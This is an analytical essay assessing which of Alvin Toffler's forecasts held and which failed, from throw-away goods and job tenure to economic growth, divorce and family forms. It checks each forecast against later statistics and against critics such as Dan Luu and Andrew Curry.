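# Alvin Toffler's forecasts: which held and which failed

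## Toffler's books, his method and how reviewers judged him

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) was an American journalist who became one of the best-known futurists. He worked in factories for about five years, then wrote about labour for newspapers and *Fortune*, and did research for IBM and other technology companies. Random House published his first great success, *Future Shock*, in 1970. The book grew out of a 1965 magazine article, "The Future as a Way of Life". It sold six million copies, according to The Bookseller's *Future Shock author Toffler dies*. Toffler used "future shock" to mean the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time.

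In *The Third Wave* (1980), Toffler divided history into an agricultural wave, an industrial wave and a third, information-based society that was just arriving, and he described its homes, offices and media in some detail. The book is more optimistic than the earlier one, promising readers "a startling and potentially hopeful pattern" beneath the turmoil of the time. Both books reached heads of government as well as ordinary readers, but an article in The New York Review of Books that traces part of China's digital transformation to Toffler calls them "all but forgotten" today.

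His wife, Heidi Toffler, had a large part in the work, though how large remains unsettled. *USA Today* reported in 2010 that publishers kept her name off *Future Shock* because they thought a male author would sell better (article preserved by the blogger geniuskey, 2010, in *엘빈 토플러의 Next 40 years*). Open Culture's *Future Shock* (2014) calls her an uncredited co-writer, and Krasnove and Serwer (2013), in *Accelerating to the Future*, treat the books as the work of both. The futurist Andrew Curry, in *Future Shock at 50*, is more cautious and says Alvin wrote "with much help". Most reviewers still write "Toffler" in the singular.

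### The acceleration argument

Toffler's 1970 forecasts rest on a chain of reasoning that starts with technology. In *Future Shock*, he writes that "technology feeds on itself": people put a workable idea to practical use, and the product spreads through society, where it prompts new ideas. New machines also combine with old ones, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of machines. Ten machines allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow over a million. In his account, growing knowledge fuels this process. European printers brought out perhaps 1,000 titles a year before 1500 and 120,000 a year by 1950.

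Toffler then argues that the loop is speeding up. He cites Frank Lynn's study of twenty major innovations, in which the average time from scientific discovery to useful product had fallen by more than 60 per cent since the start of the century. He also cites Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who timed household appliances from their first sale to their peak production. The average was thirty-four years for appliances from before 1920 and eight years for those from 1939 to 1959. This second comparison is weaker than it looks because an appliance that went on sale in 1939 had existed for only thirty-one years when *Future Shock* came out. The later average was therefore bound to be shorter than thirty-four years, though not necessarily as short as eight.

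Toffler cited several rising trends as evidence of change in society at large. Four cities had at least a million people in 1850, nineteen in 1900 and 141 in 1960. The fastest trains reached 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, aircraft reached 400 by 1938, and astronauts were circling the earth at 18,000 by the 1960s. The rich countries of the OECD grew by 4.5 to 5 per cent a year from 1960 to 1968, a rate that doubles output about every fifteen years. Toffler calculated that this could mean perhaps five doublings in a lifetime of seventy years, which would raise output to thirty-two times its level at the person's birth. Growth accelerates only if the percentage itself rises, so steady growth of 5 per cent is not acceleration. Toffler asserted that growth was accelerating too, writing that doubling times were shrinking.

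Toffler then turns from society to the individual. He breaks every situation in a person's life into five components: things, places, people, organisations and ideas. He reasons that when society changes faster, ties to all five grow shorter, so a person meets more situations in a year and more of them are unlike anything they have met before. He calls this shortening of ties "transience" and compares it to turnover in a grocery, where milk leaves the shelf sooner than canned asparagus. This is the book's most useful idea for anyone who wants to check it, because researchers can measure how long a family keeps a house or a worker keeps a job. Toffler wrote that evidence of shortening ties would strongly support his belief that life was speeding up. By the same logic, ties that held steady or lengthened would be evidence against it.

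The last link in Toffler's argument is the failure to adapt. Children learn how long things usually last, and adults whose expectations have not kept up are repeatedly caught off guard. Beyond some limit they cannot cope, and whole societies risk a "massive adaptational breakdown". Toffler had the least evidence for this link. He conceded that psychologists lacked an adequate theory of adaptation and that no medical index listed the condition he was describing. Critics have attacked the link. In Kleiner and Gordon's *The Case against Future Shock*, Art Kleiner grants that the rate of change is rising but suggests that its impact on human culture has stayed about level since the Industrial Revolution or earlier. Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* holds that the exact opposite of future shock happened.

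### What the disclaimers excuse

In his introduction, Toffler defends the book in advance against anyone who might later check its forecasts. "No serious futurist deals in 'predictions'", he writes; those belong to television oracles and newspaper astrologers. He asks readers to imagine "probably" or "in my opinion" before every "will", and to treat every date with "a grain of judgment". He also asks them to give the general theme more weight than the details, since some of his facts were out of date before printing was finished. He compares himself to medieval mapmakers and says explorers could not have found the New World without their error-filled charts.

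Much of this is fair. A forecast can be good even if it comes true five years late, and the end of one fad in 1972 does not refute an argument about fads. But if a writer calls a hundred things "probable", more than half should happen, and if far fewer do, the writer judged the probabilities badly. "In my opinion" protects Toffler more, because it makes the claim about what he believes rather than about the world. The appeal to the general theme protects him less than it seems to, because that theme is acceleration, and growth that slows down counts against it as well as against the detail.

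One of Toffler's reservations is hardly a reservation, because he writes that the obsolescence of his data helps to verify his thesis about rapid change. An outdated figure therefore counts in his favour. He also compares forecasts to maps. Explorers gained from bad maps because sailors came home and corrected them, so the comparison supports checking a rough forecast fifty years later as much as it supports publishing one.

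### Tributes and obituaries

Most of the kindest assessments appeared around the fortieth anniversary of *Future Shock* in October 2010 and Toffler's death in June 2016. Toffler Associates, the consulting firm the Tofflers founded, marked the anniversary with a forum at a private club in Washington, where it launched forty forecasts of its own for the next forty years (Toffler Associates, 2010). Ayesha and Parag Khanna, who study how people and technology change together, wrote a tribute on the event, *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of "Future Shock"*, and found nothing in the book to correct.

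The obituaries were warm but more selective. WGBH's *Future Shock Author Alvin Toffler Dies at 87* (2016) described the tone of his books as "curious intellectual musing" about what might happen, rather than a forecast of doom. The Associated Press obituary, which ran as CBS News' *Alvin Toffler, Author Of 'Future Shock,' Dies At 87 In LA*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller 'Future Shock,' dies at 87* each named errors as well as successes. Two of Toffler's coinages recur in these lists: "ad-hocracy", an organisation of temporary project teams, and "demassification", the break-up of mass production, mass media and mass society into smaller, more varied parts.

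| Assessment | Counted as right | Counted as wrong or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Khanna, 2010 | Short-lived ties to people and things; ease with virtual environments; cyborgs and artificial intelligence; over-stimulated children; ad-hocracy; powerful individuals | Nothing |
| *USA Today*, 2010, as summarised by geniuskey | News that crosses the world at once; personal computers; environmental disaster; new kinds of family; cloning; home schooling; fast-changing celebrity | Nothing specific, though the article quotes two sceptics |
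| Open Culture, 2014 | Collapse of American manufacturing; drugs like Prozac; temp jobs; the internet; instant celebrities | Underwater cities; paper clothes; a choice of skin colour |
| Associated Press on CBS News, 2016 | Email; telecommuting; teleconferences; interactive media; electronic appointment reminders; chat rooms | Underwater cities; space colonies; endless prosperity |
| Los Angeles Times, 2016 | Renewable energy; fewer traditional nuclear families; a computer-driven information age | Demassification; a future that favours small enterprise; weaker government control |

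Most of Toffler's successful forecasts are themes without quantities or dates. *USA Today* counted the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as proof that he had foreseen environmental disaster, but it is hard to imagine forty years without some event that would have counted. Cheryl Russell, a former editor of *American Demographics*, objected in the same article, as geniuskey reproduces it, that a claim put in general enough terms will always be true. Toffler Associates' page *The Toffler Legacy* credits the firm's founders in similarly general terms with foreseeing the acceleration of daily life, the decline of the nuclear family, cloning, virtual reality and information overload (having more information than a person can process, which leads to worse decisions).

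The Associated Press list is different. Email and appointment reminders, both from *The Third Wave*, are specific enough that a reader in 1980 could have said how to tell if they failed to appear. The mistake about prosperity comes from *Future Shock*, and Toffler admitted it to *Wired* in 1993: "We made the mistake of believing the economists of the time". It seriously weakened his acceleration argument, because economic growth was one of that argument's main supports.

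### Luu's scorecard and Curry's comparison

The harshest review came in 2022 from Dan Luu, a programmer who wanted to know which methods of forecasting work. To avoid hand-picking his subjects, Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to grade. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, based on the part of one Kaku book that Luu read. Luu also graded people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50 per cent, but he acknowledged that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

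Luu gave Toffler no percentage because Luu found too few concrete predictions in *Future Shock* to make one meaningful. From the claims definite enough to judge, Luu concluded that Toffler had an "incredible knack" for declaring a trend important and lasting just as it was about to stop. The examples are population growth, economic growth, the speed of travel and the shrinking delay between an idea and its use.

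Luu's charge depends on reading a forecast into Toffler's curves. That reading is well supported for economic growth, because Toffler wrote out the five doublings himself. For travel, he gave only past speeds and the image of a line leaping off the page, so the reader has to infer the future speed. Luu also makes one error, listing an eleven-year doubling time for population when Toffler's figure was for *urban* population. The general finding still holds, since growth rates and travel speeds did stop climbing, but it rests on fewer explicit statements by Toffler than Luu's wording suggests.

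However, the book also attaches dates to some forecasts, which the tributes tend to pass over. Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean well before 2000, and ad-hocracies to replace bureaucracies sometime between 1995 and 2020. The second forecast shows why reviewers disagree. Khanna and Khanna count ad-hocracy among Toffler's successes because firms had become flatter and more modular. Luu counts it as a miss because Toffler had said that top-down command would disappear, and many employers have instead used technology to watch their staff more closely. The Khannas were judging the general theme while Luu was judging the specific claim, and they could both be correct about the companies they had in view.

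Curry, who works at the School of International Futures in London, takes a position between these camps. His essay appeared in *After Shock*, a fiftieth-anniversary collection with a foreword by Deborah Westphal, the head of Toffler Associates, and contributions from Kurzweil and the astronomer Martin Rees. He describes it as more sceptical than many of the other contributions. In the version Resilience published as *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), Curry objects first to the evidence. Toffler admits that nobody can measure change absolutely, then relies on eminent people's agreement that it is speeding up, which Curry finds close to circular. Curry also objects that Toffler switches between three centuries of modern history and the boom of 1948 to 1965 to suit his argument. Many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then level. In Curry's view, Toffler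 mistook the steep part for the new normal, close to the last time anyone could have made that mistake.

Curry thinks much better of *The Third Wave* than of *Future Shock*. He asks whether a forecast has a theory of change, meaning an account of what causes what, because later events can then support or contradict it. Toffler wrote in 1980 that he was concentrating "less on acceleration" and more on where change was leading, and Curry thinks the resulting proposition, the rise of a service economy, has survived forty years of scrutiny. A 2005 PJ Media blog post, *Predicting the 21st Century in 1980*, also ranked *The Third Wave* higher, for the simpler reason that the atmosphere of the sixties soon dated *Future Shock*.

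The ranking seems right for the technology in the book but less reliable for its economics. Toffler had already reported in *Future Shock* that white-collar workers made up more than half of America's non-farm labour force by about 1956, and had declared that the first service economy had been born. The proposition that Curry admires therefore extended a shift that was about 25 years old by 1980. The Los Angeles Times listed small enterprise and weaker governments as failures, and both forecasts belong to demassification, a central idea of *The Third Wave*. Koch, in *4 Things Toffler Got Wrong*, adds Toffler's 1980 forecast that the market economy would decline. Spinuzzi (2009), in *Reading :: Future Shock*, found direct hits, near-misses and wild guesses in both books, which may be the safest summary of them.

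### Five questions for a forecast

A single mark of right or wrong hides most of what these reviewers were arguing about. Five separate questions bring it out.

1. **Could the forecast have failed?** An environmental disaster somewhere in the world within forty years could hardly have failed to occur. Cities under the sea by 2000 could fail, and did. Toffler deserves some credit for the risk even where he lost.

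2. **Was the direction right?** Toffler often said that people would do more of something or keep something for less time. Later figures can settle that much even where he gave no number.

3. **Were the size and the date right?** His "grain of judgment" covers a delay of some years. It does not cover a change that stopped at a tenth of the expected size, or one that he placed before 2000 and that has yet to begin.

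4. **Did it happen for the reason he gave?** Luu supplies a good case from another futurist. Dixon correctly foresaw that careful people would back up their data online, but he argued that they would otherwise need thousands of floppy disks, at a time when larger portable disks and tape were already in common use. A right answer of this kind is no reason to trust the next one. For Toffler the question is usually whether acceleration did the work, or whether something else did, such as prices, law or contraception.

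5. **Was it already being said?** The Associated Press noted on CBS News that Toffler was "far from alone" in seeing the economy move from manufacturing to information. strategy+business' *Alvin Toffler*, a 2006 interview, credits him with "notable prescience" for writing in 1970 that information overload and faster technological change lay ahead. Yet Toffler himself reported that he had spent five years reading scientific papers and interviewing hundreds of experts. Gathering what specialists already know and making millions of people read it is a real achievement, but the foresight in such cases belongs largely to the specialists.

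## Throw-away goods, moving house and temporary organisations

Toffler's chapter on things in *Future Shock* begins with the toy company Mattel, which offered girls a trade-in allowance on an old Barbie doll when they bought the new model. He thought the offer taught children not to grow attached to objects, and he saw the same lesson in paper napkins, non-returnable bottles and TV dinners. He believed that waste and scheming manufacturers did not fully explain the trend. He argued that durable goods made economic sense in a slow-changing world, where fifty-dollar boots that lasted ten years were cheaper than ten-dollar boots that lasted one. In his view, three pressures were now making durable goods less economical.

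Factories automate production while repair is still done by hand, so the cost of making goods falls faster than the cost of repairing them, and eventually replacement is cheaper. Products also keep improving, so a buyer who expects a better model soon has little reason to pay for one that lasts. Toffler cites a group of Miami apartment houses that were torn down after ten years because newer buildings had better air conditioning. When life changes quickly, people also cannot tell what they will need, so they buy cheap or adaptable things, or rent, rather than tie up money in anything fixed.

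### Paper dresses and cheap clothes

Toffler's most striking example was paper clothing. One department store sold simple dresses of cellulose and nylon for $1.29, slightly more than it cost to clean an ordinary dress, and he expected the price to fall below that soon. The Scott Paper Company sold about half a million paper dresses in 1966, but the fashion was already fading when the book came out. Disposable clothing is now used mainly in hospitals and as protective wear.

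Ordinary clothes became cheap enough to treat in much the same way. The Environmental Protection Agency's waste figures, which include some carpets and furnishings, imply that Americans discarded about 20 pounds of textiles each in 1970 and 104 pounds in 2018. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity that campaigns against waste, estimated in 2017 that people worldwide wore a garment 36 per cent fewer times before discarding it than they had fifteen years earlier. Toffler was right about this trend and that people would compare the price of a new garment with the cost of looking after an old one, but he was largely wrong about the cause. Sewing still requires human workers, and clothes became cheap chiefly because production moved to countries with lower wages.

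Waste as a whole gives him weaker support, because the amount each American produced rose for twenty years after *Future Shock* and then roughly levelled off. The same agency put municipal waste, which comes from shops and offices as well as homes, at 3.25 pounds per person a day in 1970, 4.57 pounds in 1990 and about 4.5 in 2017. The figure for 2018 rose to 4.9, but the agency had begun to count more kinds of food waste.

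### The car

Toffler reported that the average American owner kept a car for three and a half years, and that many richer people traded theirs in every year or two. If life had kept accelerating, that interval should have shortened, but it grew longer. IHS, a firm that tracked vehicle registrations, calculated in 2015 that Americans were keeping new cars for about six and a half years and used ones for more than five.

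Length of ownership and the age of cars both rose, though they are different measures, since an owner can sell a sound car early. The average car on American roads was 5.6 years old in 1970. S&P Global Mobility, which took over the IHS figures, put the average for cars and light trucks at 12.8 years in 2025.

None of Toffler's three pressures worked on the car as he expected. Cars never became so cheap to build that owners would throw them away rather than repair them. Much of the improvement in technology went into making engines and bodies last longer. Toffler assumed that better products would make old ones obsolete, and overlooked the possibility that products would improve by lasting longer. Uncertainty about future needs may help to explain leasing, which accounts for about a quarter of new cars and typically runs for three years, close to his figure, but most drivers still buy.

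Toffler's own explanation of the three and a half years should have made him cautious. He attributed the figure to annual model changes, heavy advertising and trade-in allowances, and he conceded that Detroit's cars got no more miles to the gallon than they had ten model years earlier. He insisted that marketing could not account for the turnover of goods in general, which he traced to the growth of knowledge. But by his account it explained much of the turnover in cars, and a buying habit created by marketing can weaken without any slowdown in technology.

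### Renting and moving house

Toffler expected people who were unsure of the future to rent far more of what they used. He counted some 9,000 American stores that rented out goods from ladders to mink coats, with total sales of about a billion dollars a year. Half of them had opened within the previous five years. Housing also seemed to be shifting towards renting. Apartments made up 8 per cent of housing starts in 1955 and 24 per cent in 1961, and in 1969 builders for the first time took out more permits for apartments than for private houses.

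The year 1969 was close to the high point. Census Bureau figures show that about two thirds of the homes authorised in 2024 were single-family houses. The share of households that owned their home was about 64 per cent in 1970, rose to 69 per cent in 2004 and was back to about 65 per cent in 2025. Toffler argued in a footnote that people who bought with a deposit of 10 per cent or less were only "surrogate owners" for the bank, with little attachment to the house. The ownership rate is therefore a poor test of his idea, and how long people stay in their homes is a better one.

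Toffler reported that 36.6 million Americans, a little under a fifth of the population, changed address between March 1967 and March 1968. More than half of the 885,000 listings in the 1969 Washington telephone book differed from the year before. Employees of IBM joked that the initials stood for "I've Been Moved". Toffler called these movers "new nomads" and thought executives, engineers and other professionals were leading the way.

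Yet Toffler also wrote that in each year since 1948 one American in five had moved. His own evidence therefore showed a high rate but no acceleration over twenty years. The rate has since fallen. In the Census Bureau's long-running annual survey, 8.4 per cent of Americans had moved in the year to March 2021, then the lowest share since the series began in 1948, and the rate has stayed below 10 per cent since. A larger Census survey gives a higher figure, about 12 per cent in 2023, but it too has been falling. The drop from one in five to 8.4 per cent lengthens the average time between moves from five years to about twelve. Likely reasons for the decline include an older population, expensive housing and the difficulty of relocating a couple who both have jobs.

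Toffler did much better on travel. About four million Americans a year were going overseas when he wrote, and more than forty million went in 2019, although the population had grown by only about 60 per cent. In the same chapter, he treated travel and relocation as two signs of a weakening tie to place. But cheap flights may have made it easier to stay put, because people can now visit a distant city or family without moving there.

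### Ad-hocracy and the length of jobs

Toffler's case against bureaucracy draws on a foundry where he worked as a young man. When a machine broke down, the worker told the foreman, who told the production supervisor, who told the maintenance supervisor, who sent a crew. The message took four steps up and down the hierarchy and one across. If the worker could call maintenance directly, one or two of the four vertical steps would disappear. Automation was making idle time more expensive, and unfamiliar problems need more information than routine ones. Toffler therefore expected managers to bypass the chain of command more often and to hand new problems to temporary teams.

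Toffler had impressive examples of organisations becoming less permanent. Lockheed set up an organisation of 11,000 people, planned to last five years, to build 58 military transport aircraft. In one three-year period, 66 of the 100 largest American industrial companies announced major reorganisations. George Kozmetsky, a business school dean, expected organisations that deal mainly with non-routine problems to employ 65 per cent of American workers by 2001. The social psychologist Warren Bennis expected bureaucracy to disappear in 25 to 50 years.

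Toffler made both a modest and a bold forecast about organisations, without distinguishing them. In one passage he says that temporary teams "do not necessarily replace permanent functional structures" but drain them of people and power. Elsewhere he says that powerful forces doom bureaucracy to destruction. The modest forecast has held up fairly well. Project teams are ordinary in large firms. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf found in *The Flattening Firm* (2006) that the number of levels between chief executives and division heads in some 300 large American companies fell by about a quarter between 1986 and 1999.

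The bold forecast failed. Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini, who write on management and want to end bureaucracy, calculated in *The End of Bureaucracy* (2018) that the number of American managers and administrators had more than doubled since 1983, while employment in other occupations had grown by 44 per cent. Wulf reported in 2012 that chief executives of flatter firms had often become more involved in decisions below them. Removing layers can therefore strengthen control from the top. In the foundry example, Toffler assumed instead that a shorter chain of command would move decisions downwards.

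Job tenure is one test of Toffler's claim that workers' ties to organisations would grow shorter. He cited a Labor Department survey in which Americans had held their current jobs for an average of 4.2 years, down from 4.6 three years earlier. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2024* (2024), the median worker had been with the same employer for 3.9 years in January 2024. The two figures don't show that Toffler's trend continued, because they measure different things. Surveys before 1983 asked when people had started their present *job*, so someone promoted a year earlier might give the date of the promotion even after ten years with the company. Since 1983 the surveys have asked about time with the current employer.

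On comparable figures, median job tenure in the United States has both risen and fallen since 1983. It was 3.5 years in 1983, much the same in 2000, and 4.6 years in 2012 and 2014 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2014). By 2024 it had fallen to 3.9 years, still above the 1983 level. Among workers aged 25 and over, tenure has stayed at about five years for four decades, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI), an American research body. EBRI adds that most workers never spent their careers with a single employer. If so, the past that Toffler contrasted with the new transience was less stable than he assumed.

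Some of the detail in the tenure figures supports Toffler. EBRI's *While Median Tenure During Past 40 Years for Workers Remains Around Five Years* (2025) reports that the median has held steady because a rise among women has offset a significant fall among men. The fall among men is more relevant to Toffler's forecast, because the loyal "organisation man" whose disappearance he announced was male. An ageing workforce also pushes the median up, because older people have had more time to build up tenure. Within age groups, tenure has recently shortened, from 7.9 to 7.0 years between 2014 and 2024 for workers aged 45 to 54, and from 3.0 to 2.7 for those aged 25 to 34. Part of this may reflect the good job market of 2024, since people change employers more readily when work is plentiful.

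The pattern by occupation fits his argument much less well. Toffler thought that turnover was highest and rising fastest among scientists, engineers, professionals and managers, the groups "most characteristic of the future". The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that managers had a median tenure of 5.7 years in 2024 and architects and engineers 4.9, against 2.0 years for workers who prepare and serve food. Short tenures are mostly found in low-paid service work, and often among young workers.

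Toffler gave himself a reason to dismiss all such figures. He wrote that it "makes little difference" whether measurable job turnover was rising, because the statistics ignored transfers between departments. He had a point about the statistics, but he had just cited the drop in job tenure from 4.6 to 4.2 years as evidence. He could not fairly accept the figures only when tenure fell.

### Growth, population and speed

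Toffler expected shorter ties because he believed that society was speeding up. He wrote that growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year was not uncommon among the most industrialised countries. He cited French industrial production, which rose 5 per cent in the 29 years before the Second World War and about 220 per cent, or about 7 per cent a year, between 1948 and 1965. But the earlier period included a world war and the Depression, and the later one began while France was still rebuilding, so the contrast exaggerates any lasting acceleration.

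Growth soon slowed. The American economy grew by 4.5 per cent a year from 1960 to 1968. At that rate, output in 2024 would have been nearly eleven times its 1970 level, but according to government accounts it was a little over four times. Since 2000, growth has averaged about 2 per cent, which doubles output every 35 years. At that rate, output would quadruple over a seventy-year life, instead of growing thirty-two-fold as in Toffler's account. Japan, which led his list at 9.8 per cent, has averaged less than 1 per cent since the early 1990s.

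World population growth had peaked before the book appeared. United Nations estimates put it at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and below 1 per cent now. Toffler said the world's cities were growing by 6.5 per cent a year, which would double their population in eleven years. Their population did not double until the late 1990s. If his rate had lasted until 2025, cities would have held more than 40 billion people, about five times the world's actual population.

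The top speed of human travel stopped rising almost at once. The crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, and nobody has travelled appreciably faster since. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but today's airliners fly no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. In his essay on Resilience, Curry also says that Toffler's series of speeds, from camel caravans to space capsules, compares forms of travel that aren't comparable.

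### The S-curve objection

Curry's main objection, that Toffler mistook a passing phase of rapid growth for a permanent rate, depends on how growth slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room that remains. Suppose sales of a product can reach at most 100 million a year and start out growing at 10 per cent. They grow by 9.9 per cent at one million, 5 per cent at 50 million and 1 per cent at 90 million. Plotted over time, annual sales form an S-shaped curve.

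An observer is most likely to go wrong at the middle of the curve. At 50 million, sales are rising by 2.5 million a year, the largest annual increase they will ever reach, and a forecaster who extends the line from there will badly overestimate later sales. The percentage growth rate gives an earlier warning, because it has already halved by then.

The usual reply is that a new technology starts a new curve when the old one levels off. Luu reports that Ray Kurzweil acknowledges S-curves and relies on this reply to keep forecasting exponential growth. Sometimes a successor does arrive, as when jets took over from propeller aircraft that were nearing their limit. But nothing has replaced jets for ordinary passengers, and the S-curve model cannot predict whether anything will. The model also doesn't explain everything Toffler got wrong. An S-curve climbs and then levels off, but the share of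 Americans who moved each year was flat for twenty years and later fell by half. Car owners reversed a habit instead of reaching a limit.

### What Toffler conceded, and where he was right

In later interviews Toffler returned to the mistake about growth that he had admitted to *Wired*. He told *New Scientist* in 1994 that the great weakness of *Future Shock* was that it "wasn't radical enough" (part of the interview is reposted in Afflictor's blog post *Change Was Going To Accelerate And The Speed Of Change Could Induce Disorientation*). He and Heidi had argued that industrial civilisation itself was in crisis, yet had accepted economists' assurances that there would never be another recession. Rumney (1999) reports in *Local businesses are missing the third economic wave* that Toffler volunteered the same point to a South African journalist five years later.

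Toffler deserves credit for the admission, but it covers only part of his mistake. By his account, the economists promised that post-war growth would continue, whereas he had claimed that it would accelerate. He also presented the error as a failure to follow his own idea far enough, although slower growth is evidence against that idea.

The best defence of Toffler is that some turnover did speed up where his three pressures were strongest, most clearly in electronics. Chips became cheaper and better every year while repairs still took a technician's time, so replacing a device often made more sense than mending it. American households once kept the same wired telephone for decades, but by the mid-2010s they were replacing smartphones after about two years. Software changes even faster. Publishers used to sell a new version of a program every few years, whereas browsers now update themselves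 every few weeks. Phone turnover has since begun to slow, however, as it did with cars. As each new model has offered less of an improvement on the last, owners have started to keep their phones for three years or more.

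## Family change, reproduction and biotechnology

Toffler expected marriages to grow shorter, along with people's ties to cars, homes and employers. In "The Fractured Family", a chapter of *Future Shock*, he observed that people now marry for love, which he thought lasted only while two people developed at about the same pace. When society changes quickly, one partner may change class, beliefs or career while the other doesn't, and longer lives give couples more years to drift apart. He concluded that most people would stop expecting marriage to be permanent.

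### Likely families and merely possible ones

Toffler called serial marriage "the mainstream marriage pattern of tomorrow" and expected the average number of marriages per person to rise "slowly but relentlessly". He predicted that young people would leave home in their mid-teens and often begin with a trial marriage, with or without a ceremony. By their early twenties, many would be "well into their second marriages". Couples in their late thirties would often part once their children had left home. The third marriage might be the first to last, though retirement would end some of those too.

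He was almost as confident about children. He predicted that careers would require so much moving that more young and middle-aged couples would be childless, and that many would put off having a family until they retired.

He left the more exotic arrangements to "innovative minorities", such as communes, group marriages of elderly people, polygamy, and professional parents, who would raise other people's children for pay. He composed a newspaper advertisement for one professional-parent household, with a father of 39, a mother of 36, a grandmother of 67 and a vacancy for one child on a five-year contract. At first he said only that somebody was certain to propose professional parenthood, but by the end of the chapter he called it a likely development. He was more tentative about gay couples, writing that "the day may also come" when a court decides that two stable, well-educated homosexuals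 might make decent parents.

### Divorce rose, then fell

For a decade, the divorce figures seemed to support Toffler's forecast. The American rate was 9.2 divorces per 1,000 married women in 1960, according to *Is the Divorce Rate Really Declining?*, a Daily Citizen article from the Christian group Focus on the Family. It reached 14.9 in 1970 and peaked at 22.6 in 1980, and has mostly fallen since. Westrick-Payne (2025), of Bowling Green State University, put it at 14.2 in 2024, slightly lower than in 1970, when Toffler's book came out. Divorce is still much more common than in 1900, when the rate was 4.1, according to Loo (2024) in *Divorce*. Divorces peaked later in England and Wales, where the Office for National Statistics counted about 58,000 in 1970, 165,000 in 1993 and 103,000 in 2023.

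Researchers disagree about whether the decline in American divorce is good news, but neither explanation supports Toffler's forecast. Jake Hays of the Pew Research Center, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Divorce rate reaches lowest point since peaking in 1980* (2025), points out that more of the people who marry now have degrees, and graduates divorce less. Daily Citizen's *Could the Divorce Decline Actually Be Bad News?* reports that the writer Leah Libresco Sargeant thinks the decline mainly reflects people failing to form couples in the first place. The share of 40-year-old Americans who had never married rose from 6 per cent in 1980 to 25 per cent in 2021.

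Because so many people never married, those who did would have had to marry about a quarter more often to keep Toffler's average from falling. Instead, the marriage rate fell from more than 10 per 1,000 people in the early 1980s to 6.2 in 2022, according to PBS's *Marriages in the U.S. are back to pre-pandemic levels*. A Census Bureau survey in 2009 found that only about 3 per cent of Americans aged 15 and over had married three times or more.

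Toffler also got the trend in marriage age backwards. He wrote that people were leaving home, marrying and having children ever sooner, but the median age of American brides had reached its low in 1956 and was already rising slowly. *American family life has changed dramatically in 50 years* (McFall, 2026) puts it at 21.3 in 1976 and 28.6 in 2026. As for leaving home in the mid-teens, *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates on America's Families and Living Arrangements* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025) reports that 58 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24 live in their parents' home, though it counts students in dormitories as living with their parents.

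Toffler's forecast of a retirement crisis did better. Carle's *Divorce U.S. style* reports research by the sociologists Susan Brown and I-Fen Lin, who found divorce at record levels among baby boomers while younger couples were divorcing less. His forecast of trial marriage also did better, if the term covers living together. The U.S. Census Bureau's *More First-Time Moms Live With an Unmarried Partner* reports that about 24 per cent of American women who had a first child between 2020 and 2024 were living with an unmarried partner, up from around 17 per cent in the early 1990s. However, Toffler treated trial marriage as the first step in a series of marriages, and for many couples living together has replaced marriage.

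### Fewer births and more people living alone

Toffler correctly forecast that American families would become smaller and that people would have children later. He later claimed to have foreseen the smaller families in an interview that Luu quotes. Official statistics show much the same change in the United States and Britain.

| Measure | United States, 1970 | United States, latest | England and Wales, about 1970 | England and Wales, latest |
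|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births per woman, at that year's rates | 2.5 | 1.6 (2024) | 2.4 | 1.4 (2024) |
| Mother's average age at first birth | 21.4 | 27.5 (2023) | 23.7 | about 29 (2022) |
| Births outside marriage | 11% | 40% (2023) | 8% | 51% (2022) |
| One-person households | 17% | about 30% (2026) | 18% | about 30% (2021) |

Women put off a first child by about six years, far less than the forty Toffler had in mind, and only about a thousand of the 3.6 million American births each year are to women over 50. Permanent childlessness has risen and fallen. Pew found that 10 per cent of women in their early forties had no children in 1976, 20 per cent in 2006 and 14 per cent in 2016. More recently, childlessness has risen except among older women, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *From Families and Housing to Business and Income* (2025).

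The growth in living alone is a larger omission. One-person households rose from 7.7 per cent of the American total in 1940 (Axios, *People living alone on rise as coupled households decline, Census data shows*, 2023) to three in ten by 2026 (International Business Times, *Census Bureau Finds Three in 10 U.S. Households Now Consist of One*, 2026). Married couples fell from 71 per cent of households in 1970 to 47 per cent in 2022 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates on Families and Living Arrangements*). Toffler did write that being single would be "no crime", but the eight family forms he listed at the end of his survey of experiments all bring people together in new combinations. He was looking for replacements for the nuclear family, and much of what replaced it was people living alone, such as widows and young professionals.

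Toffler's forecast about single fathers holds up well. He expected more households in which one unmarried adult lived with children, and said that some of those adults would be men. According to McFall, 7 per cent of American children in one-parent homes lived with their father in 1976, and 19 per cent did in 2026. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau* (2026) reports that most children still live with two parents, though the share has fallen from 80 to 71 per cent.

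Toffler's most accurate forecast in the chapter was that gay couples would raise children. He based it on how quickly homosexuality was gaining acceptance, citing England's decriminalisation of 1967 and a Dutch priest who had "married" two men. The change happened roughly as he reasoned, though it took decades. The Netherlands opened both marriage and adoption to same-sex couples in 2001, and the United States Supreme Court extended marriage to them nationwide in 2015. The Census Bureau found that about 15 per cent of the roughly one million same-sex couples in the United States had children at home in 2019.

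Professional parenthood never appeared in the form Toffler described. Foster care and day nurseries fill part of that role, but foster care mostly serves children in danger, and children in nurseries go home at night. Toffler thought millions of parents would gladly hand their children over to professionals, but Pew's analysis of time diaries suggests otherwise. American mothers' time on child care rose from about 10 hours a week in 1965 to 14 in 2011, and fathers' time rose from 2.5 hours to 7. Toffler also expected communes to spread once computers let people work from home, but they stayed rare after remote work arrived.

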